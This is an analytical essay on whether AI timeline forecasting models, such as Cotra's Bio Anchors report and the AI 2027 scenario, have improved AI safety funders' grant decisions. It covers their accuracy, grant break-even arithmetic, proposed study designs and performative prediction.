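| 4 | Survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic | 13 |

METR thinks its study understates the benefit of AI, partly because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo suspects that Anthropic's staff overstate the benefit. Switching from one figure to the other moves the date by about two and a half years.

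### What moved the money?

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, so Cotra's report cannot have prompted that decision. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) quotes Berger's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years. So Karnofsky was already using an explicit probability before any of these models existed.

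The report doesn't seem to have influenced individual grants much either. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that most decisions on technical AI safety grants from 2015 to 2022 were based on rules of thumb, such as whether a good researcher cared about safety. Her account is credible because she had reason to want her own research to matter. The report may still have affected Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI, but Berger's annual reviews give other reasons for changes in spending. For example, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) attributes an expansion of work on catastrophic risks to a "chaotic macro environment".

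In the 2025 review, Berger writes that Open Philanthropy had increased its spending on technical AI safety too slowly, committing only about $50 million in 2024. He blames difficulty in hiring, disappointing results from past grants, and slowness to notice that AI progress was making the research more useful. This delay happened even though the organization's own staff had built two of the most detailed timeline models available. A median date in the 2040s or 2050s might even have encouraged patience, though Berger does not suggest that it did.

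Spending on technical safety then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In March 2025 Berger had already announced a call for proposals that would allocate at least $40 million, and possibly much more, over the next few months. He explains the increase by saying that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier, leaving money and people as the main shortages. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* similarly cites steady AI progress and many developers' expectation of human-level AI within a decade.

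A funder could have reached the same conclusion without a model, by watching AI progress. In the letter, Berger admits that people who expected AI to advance quickly had made better predictions than he did. He cites METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capabilities index, which both measure existing systems. The models may have helped indirectly, since Cotra's report popularized the idea of time horizons, but that doesn't show that the dates they forecast were accurate.

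A more accurate forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would also have limited value to Coefficient Giving as long as it favours work that seems good in many possible futures, because a forecast is worth nothing to a funder who would make the same grants whatever the date. But Coefficient Giving has also set up a team to prepare projects in case powerful AI arrives soon, and the value of those projects depends heavily on timing. Berger says there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and he is considering rebuilding an in-house AI research team to help close it.

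The $25 million programme, which paid for harder tests of AI "agents" (systems that carry out tasks on their own), has a better-documented link to forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which participants predicted that AI would soon outgrow most existing tests. The institute also found that progress on those tests would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Its chief executive writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute was told this had played a role in the programme, and that the funder's public write-up cites the tournament.

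The forecasters make this claim themselves, but the citation partly supports it. It is less clear what the funder would have done without the tournament. Cotra, who ran the programme, says she wanted early warning of whether agents would become highly effective. She might have had the same idea anyway, because people following AI could see that the tests were becoming too easy for new systems.

Cotra believes careful research improves funding decisions. For example, it let her work with researchers to improve their proposals. But she acknowledges that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas with less effort. Nobody has compared the results of the two approaches.

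### Companies and governments

The institute's chief executive also says its forecasts have informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards they need as their systems become more capable. He says the institute has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies. He cannot publish most of the details, but the institute has shown case studies to its funders.

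These claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot check whether any decision changed. One reader replied that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the forecasts. The institute also points to citations in major policy reports and newspapers. These show that people use the forecasts as evidence, but not that anyone changed a plan because of them.

Anthropic has forecast that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. The institute's chief executive says that a similar forecast by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, informs much of the company's work and its dealings with policymakers. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by then at only about 6%, using its own definition of the term. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but calls for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that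 people could check sooner. A company that builds AI would have reasons to plan for rapid progress anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the forecast shaped Anthropic's strategy.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Cotra's largest known error was underestimating how quickly software would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that she and Davidson expected better software to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, when the actual figure was about 3 times. Total effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. By the formula above, a gap that would take 30 years to close at the lower rate takes about 16 at the higher one.

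Cotra had based the software estimate mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent less time on the estimate than on any other main part of the model. In 2025, John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. The retrospective counts this as a success for the method because 2030 matches current expectations, but agreement with other forecasts doesn't show that the date is right. So far, researchers can test the model's growth rates against data much better than they can test its estimate of how much computation human-level AI needs.

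The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has more short-term predictions to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. For instance, the scenario predicted a best score of 85% on a test of software repair in mid-2025, and the actual best was 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

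They got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. Time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected central version of the model.

By mid-2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo was using about 75%. The automated coder would then arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the true pace is 60%. One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply to a review on Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders says this is mostly because the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

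The Forecasting Research Institute has found the opposite error among the people it surveys. Its chief executive writes that most forecasters seem to be substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities, and that he has been "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of both typical experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other subjects).

Other forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a group whose predictions for 2025 were too high overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' total revenue by a factor of about two. A funder therefore can't correct every forecast by the same amount, as an oil company might. It would need to know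 those forecasters' record on that kind of question.

### Do the models add anything to judgment?

Critics argue that these models make guesses look more precise than they are. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's complicated model could depend on one or two parameters, and that many of its parameters were rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important quantities that were uncertain and could change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving by the date that is now the median forecast.

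Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, rejected the whole approach, partly because he expected some new discovery to make the calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such discovery had occurred by 2026 and that progress had stayed fairly smooth and measurable. It also argues in the model's defense that correcting its growth rates produced a much more plausible date. Crox could find and replace the faulty number because Cotra had written it down, which is an advantage of explicit models over intuition.

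A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether METR's time horizons use the right units for comparing AI with people. The group agrees that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for its model, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It now gives more weight to uplift.

All three of the group's methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds reassuring. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three and already had views about the answer. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased, and Eli Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own inputs for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

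The forecasters also override their model. An earlier version gave a median of December 2028 for a somewhat stronger kind of AI coder, but Lifland's own forecast was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. The current model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which Brendan Halstead lowered to 60%, mainly to allow for things the model leaves out. The final forecast is therefore still partly intuition. Such adjustments are sensible, and decision analysts have always treated a model as an aid to judgment.

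Until 2026 the group had not made clear whether its dates were forecasts of when AI would actually arrive or of when it could arrive if nothing except technical limits slowed it down, and its forecasters had interpreted the question differently. They have now settled on the second meaning, so a funder deciding when to spend still has to estimate how much regulation or other delays will matter.

### Has the spending on forecasting paid off?

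A former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold argues in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that forecasting has not changed strategy or funding. The forecaster estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Donors to other causes, by contrast, can point to millions of hens out of cages or lives saved from malaria. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* had earlier made a similar complaint about the forecasting platforms Metaculus and INFER, but allowed that they might have some private influence.

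The $100 million covers much more than models of AI, including platforms, software and research on forecasting in general, so it is not a good measure of what the AI models cost. But the demand for examples of better decisions applies to those models too.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replies that forecasting should be compared with other research whose benefits are spread widely, such as the work of think tanks. He argues that donors and governments spend billions on AI policy, so it is reasonable to spend a small fraction of that on understanding what is likely to happen. This argument has the same weakness as the one that decision analysis was cheap for Kodak, since it assumes that the forecasts improve decisions. Another defender of forecasting knew of organizations with combined budgets of over $100 billion a year that were interested in forecasts, but expected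 that most organizations with such an interest would do nothing substantive with them.

Coefficient Giving has since changed how it funds this work. In February 2026 it announced in its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects on AI-assisted forecasting than planned. It closed the fund on 30 March but still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. It gave no reason in either notice, so the closure is not evidence that the forecasts failed to help.

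Coefficient Giving has also kept paying for information about AI's progress. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI builds models such as GATE, but it also measures what current AI systems can do, and Berger says this kind of evidence changed his own expectations.

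## What evidence would show that AI forecasting models improve strategy and funding?

A forecast of when powerful AI will arrive can improve a funder's choices only if some grants do more good when it arrives early and others when it arrives late. Suppose a funder can afford one of two grants. Grant X produces 10 units of benefit if transformative AI comes early, say before 2032, and 2 units if it comes later. Grant Y produces 4 units if AI comes early and 6 if it comes late. (These figures, like those in the later calculations, are invented.) If p is the chance of early arrival, the expected benefits are

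X: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

Y: 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p.

The two are equal when p is 40%, so the funder should choose X above that point and Y below it.

| Chance of early arrival | Expected benefit of X | Expected benefit of Y | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.4 | 5.4 | Y |
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.0 | X |
| 70% | 7.6 | 4.6 | X |

A model that raises the funder's estimate from 30% to 50% switches the grant from Y to X. The funder gains 1 unit if 50% is right, but loses 1 unit if 30% was right. A model that raises the estimate from 50% to 70% does not change the grant, however accurate the model is.

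To show that a model helped, a researcher therefore needs evidence that it moved the funder's estimate across the break-even point and that the new estimate was better than the old one. The benefits assigned to the grants must also be roughly right. If X would really produce 7 units when AI comes early, the break-even point is 57%, and if it would produce 14, it is 29%. In both cases, moving the estimate from 30% to 50% should not change the choice.

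Funders usually divide their money among grants, so a forecast can also change how much each grant gets. Suppose a grant's benefit grows with the square root of its funding, so that a quarter of the money produces half the benefit. The funder should then give X 59% of the budget if the chance of early arrival is 50%, and 73% if it is 70%. But if 70% is right, moving the extra money to X raises the total benefit by only about 1%. A study that measured only how much money moved would therefore exaggerate the model's value.

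### How well do funders predict their own grants?

Some funders already score predictions about their grants. When staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) proposed a grant, they could add predictions, such as a 70% chance that a group would have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain by 2018. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false.

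Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Their calibration was good, adding only about 0.004 to that score. They were weaker on resolution, the ability to tell which events would happen, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Prieto notes that staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they might do better with more time. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them.

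Staff usually scored their own predictions and may have judged the ambiguous ones generously. The unscored predictions may also differ from the scored ones, because many were about grants that were still running.

GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, did a similar exercise. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Likely events happened somewhat less often than its researchers had predicted, and unlikely ones somewhat more often. The researchers were also often too optimistic about timelines. In one case they gave a 60% chance that a water programme would reach a certain cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but by then they didn't have enough new data to recalculate it.

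Neither analysis compares grants made with predictions to grants made without them. Many of the predictions are also about milestones, such as hiring staff or renewing the grant, and a project can meet all its milestones without doing much good. The scores therefore provide some evidence of how well funders forecast, but little of whether they value their grants correctly.

GiveWell has also bought forecasts of outside events, which is closer to what an AI funder does. In March 2025 it paid the forecasting firm Good Judgment $72,000 to predict future US foreign aid, partly to inform its grant strategy. That month it also collected forecasts of US health aid for 2025 to 2027, including some from the public on Metaculus. GiveWell can soon check which forecasts were accurate and whether they changed any grants, while a funder that buys a forecast of transformative AI may have to wait decades.

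### Would a funder act on a better forecast?

An experiment with US officials suggests that many funders would underreact to differences in programmes' impact. In 2021 the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES), a US government team, asked 192 federal employees at 22 agencies the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes. OES's *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports that when a programme's impact doubled, the employees valued it only 33% more (90% confidence interval 21% to 45%).

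Toma and Bell (2022) also tested two decision aids in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected. They report that the aids raised the officials' response from 33% to about 53%.

A funder who underreacts this much could lose the benefit of a good AI forecast. When the chance of early arrival rises from 30% to 50%, the expected benefit of grant X rises by 36% and that of Y falls by 7%. If the funder's valuations changed by only a third as much, X would rise from 4.4 to about 4.9 and Y would fall from 5.4 to about 5.3, so the funder would wrongly stay with Y. If they changed by 53% as much, the two grants would be about level at 5.2. A simple calculator that works out each grant's expected benefit might therefore help as much as a better forecast.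 However, the officials were judging invented programmes and might take more care with a real budget.

### Four studies that could test the models

There seems to be no completed randomized trial of whether forecasts improve funding. One commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, apparently the economist Eva Vivalt, knew of none but was working on one. Another commenter, who organized a survey of AI forecasts, said the survey's impact was unclear and called the decision to run it again in 2026 "borderline".

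In *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, Vivalt (2025) says evidence-based policy requires evidence, the ability to interpret it, and the willingness and capacity to act on it. A model could fail at any of these stages, so a good study should record people's beliefs as well as their grants. The studies proposed below are sized for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, as in the earlier calculations.

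| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Rough size | Result that would count against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant panels | Panels of three experienced grantmakers | Full model, simple trend line or equal discussion time, at random | Share of the budget that goes to the better grant | 45 panels | Panels with the model do no better than those with the trend line |
| Recorded choices | Grantmakers with real decisions to make | Model or equally long discussion, at random | Changes in their choices, with reasons | 60 decisions | The model changes no more choices than discussion does |
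| Scored predictions | Teams that build the models | Trend line; the funder's own staff | Brier score on events within two years | At least 110 questions | The model scores no better than the trend line |
| Replayed models | Every published model that meets a fixed rule | Trend line; what the funder actually did | When each would have advised a change in spending | Perhaps ten models | The trend line would have given equally good advice sooner |

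**Grant panels.** The panels would divide a budget between grants like X and Y for several invented technologies. Researchers would generate the data on each technology's progress, much as Goodwin and colleagues generated sales figures, so they would know the true chance of early arrival. That chance should be above the break-even point in half the cases and below it in the rest, so that panels can't succeed by always expecting rapid progress. The model's builders must not generate the data, because data that followed the model's assumptions would guarantee its success.

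If the share of the budget going to the better grant has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across panels, and panels' first and final allocations have a correlation of 0.7, detecting a 15-point difference between two groups would take about 15 panels in each. The full model's advantage over a trend line may well be smaller than that. Detecting a 7.5-point difference would take about 57 panels in each group, or more than 500 people altogether, so the researchers would probably have to recruit grantmakers from other fields.

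Before seeing the model, each grantmaker would write down a provisional choice, the chance that AI comes early, and the benefit of each grant if AI comes early or late. The benefit estimates determine that person's break-even probability. If it is 40% and the model raises their estimate from 30% to 50%, the choice should change. If the estimate rises from 50% to 70% and the person switches grants anyway, something other than the forecast was responsible, and the written reasons might show what it was.

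The 60 decisions in the table are enough only if the model changes far more choices than discussion does, as in the earlier example (40% against 10%). If the model changed only 20%, the study would need about 200 decisions in each group. Even that smaller effect might justify the model's cost. If a model cost $1 million and each correct switch increased the good done per dollar by 20%, as switching from Y to X does at 50%, the model would pay for itself by correctly redirecting about 3% of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025.

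Commissioned research would be an easy place to start this study. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has completed such research to inform Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. When they next commission research, the grantmakers could record their choices before the results arrive.

**Scored predictions.** The modellers would use their model to predict results that other people will measure within two years, such as AI companies' revenue or METR's time horizons. They would publish these predictions in advance, alongside predictions from a simple trend line. If the difference between the model's and the trend line's Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, detecting an average advantage of 0.04 takes about 110 questions. The number needed is probably higher, because one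 surprise in AI progress can affect many answers at once. *AI 2027*'s graders had 15 predictions.

Poor scores would be stronger evidence against a model than good scores would be in its favor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, warns that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. A model could predict next year's revenue very well and still be wrong about how capable AI must become to replace human experts.

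Researchers could also check which decisions older models would have supported. If "early" means by the date of today's median forecast, Cotra's 2020 model gave human-level AI a chance below 10% of arriving early, which would have favoured grant Y. Davidson's model with corrected growth rates would have given a chance of about 50%, which would have favoured grant X. Nobody yet knows when human-level AI will arrive, but researchers could still test whether the models would have improved spending decisions. A model would have been useful if, using only the information available at the time, it had supported bringing forward the increase in safety funding that Berger thinks Open Philanthropy made too late.

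Hindsight is the main danger, so the researchers should fix the list of models and the rule for turning dates into grants before they calculate anything, and use each model's original inputs. They could also disguise the cases so the people judging the advice don't recognize them. Or they could give the decision to an older language model whose training data ended before the date in question, though older language models tend to forecast less well. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) similarly scores language models' forecasts only on results released after the models' cut-off dates.

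Many older forecasts are also unsuitable for a replay. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and that the information needed to judge even the precise ones could be hard to find.

### An outcome that happens only once

When transformative AI arrives, its timing will be only weak evidence of which forecast was better. Suppose the model's forecast gives a 50% chance of early arrival, the funder's earlier forecast gave 30%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. An early arrival should raise the observer's probability that the model was right to only about 63%, and a late arrival should raise the probability that the funder was right to about 58%.

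A randomized trial doesn't solve this problem. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) considers a trial that gives weather forecasts to some farmers and not to others. Even with perfect measurements of each farmer's results, the trial could not estimate the forecasts' average value, because all the farmers experience the same weather. The researchers would have to repeat it over several years and regions. A funder can't repeat the arrival of transformative AI. If it arrives early, every panel that chose X will look wise, including any that chose it for bad reasons.

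The monsoon study also shows that measuring changes in decisions has more statistical power than measuring results, provided researchers can identify every decision that the forecasts affect. This is a reason to record grantmakers' choices. But a changed choice is an improvement only if the forecast behind it is good, so researchers would still need the scored predictions.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

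Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls performative prediction. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. It became a target that companies had to meet to avoid falling behind. Forecasts of rapid AI progress might similarly speed up progress by attracting money and talent, or slow it down by prompting regulation. According to a comment quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the AI 2027 team says it doesn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy and hopes its scenario won't happen.

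Sometimes no forecast can be correct, because people act on the forecast and change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and the distancing prevents those cases. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and cases soar.

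In other situations a correct forecast exists but is hard to find. Suppose the chance of early AI is 20% plus half of the published forecast, because the forecast attracts investment. A forecast of 40% would then be correct. A forecast of 60% would raise the true chance to 50%, so it would be too high by 10 points, instead of the 20 it would be if the chance had stayed at 40%.

One solution is a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome separately for each possible response. In the Covid example, "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. An AI model could likewise give one date if governments limit computing power and another if they don't. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts because they tell decision makers what difference an action would make. But Boeken and colleagues show that the method is guaranteed to work only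 if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the response it names. An AI forecast that also drew researchers into the field would not meet that condition.

Scoring conditional forecasts creates another problem, because the forecaster can influence which prediction gets tested. Suppose grant A has a 50% chance of success and grant B has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the funder will choose A, and the expected Brier score will be 0.25 (lower is better). If the forecaster falsely puts A at 5%, the funder will choose B, the false forecast for A will never be tested, and the expected score will improve to 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in such situations. One of their remedies combines a suitably scaled accuracy score with a reward for how well the decision turns out, so the forecaster gains by helping the funder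 choose well.

### Valuing the grants

The panel study invented the benefits of its grants, but a real funder has to estimate them. A pilot by the Federation of American Scientists suggests a partial solution. In autumn 2023, it asked 20 experts to each review one of five life science proposals. According to the federation's *Predicting Progress*, the experts estimated each milestone's chance of success and its scientific and social impact if it succeeded. To make the impact forecasts checkable, they predicted the score a similar independent panel would give the project some years after it was finished.

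AI funders could use the same method without telling the later panel which grants a model had influenced. But the later panel might share the first one's mistakes, and it would see only the projects that got funded. Reviewers in the pilot also found social impact the hardest thing to judge, and complained that some milestones were so vague that researchers could meet them without achieving their purpose.

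The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show that the method picks better projects. The federation proposes that American science agencies test the method by collecting such forecasts during ordinary reviews without using them to choose projects. Researchers could then compare the projects the agencies funded with those they would have funded based on the forecasts.

An AI funder could easily do the same with a timeline model. If the model's list and the funder's actual list differed on only 1% of the money, the model would be of little use. If they differed on 30%, it would be worth paying for the slower studies to find out which list was better.

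### Funders who listen to one another

Funders of AI safety research probably read many of the same forecasts, which could spoil a comparison between funders. If 40% of the people in the comparison group already know and believe the model, the study needs nearly three times as many participants. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing an unpublished update to the model, which would also prevent the forecast from changing AI progress during the test.

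A model may also help a funder less when other funders use it too. If grant X can use only 10 million, the first funder to switch to it may do a lot of good, while a second funder with the same model adds little. If the model is wrong, several funders could make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

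### Do consistency, agreement or faster revision count?

Evidence of better grants could take many years, so funders may want to rely on quicker signs. One that deserves some weight is whether a funder's choices are consistent with its own estimates. If a grantmaker puts the chance of early arrival at 60% but chooses Y, the choice conflicts with its own figures, and a model that exposes the conflict has been useful. The OES experiment measured something similar. But consistency makes a bad forecast more harmful. A funder that wrongly puts the chance at 50% and consistently acts on that estimate will choose X, while a careless one might choose Y by accident and do better.

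Agreement among people who use the same model is very weak evidence that the model improves decisions, because they will tend to agree even if it is wrong. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more useful than consensus, because decision makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. It would be stronger evidence if two grantmakers used a model to find that settling their dispute could not change the grant.

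Faster revision might have helped Open Philanthropy increase its safety funding sooner, but a funder can also revise too much. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at 50%, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. A swing from 30% to 70% adds 0.16, so a forecaster who moved between those figures every month would reach 1.92 in a year, almost eight times the expected total, and would mostly be reacting to noise. A funder that followed these swings would switch between X and Y every month.
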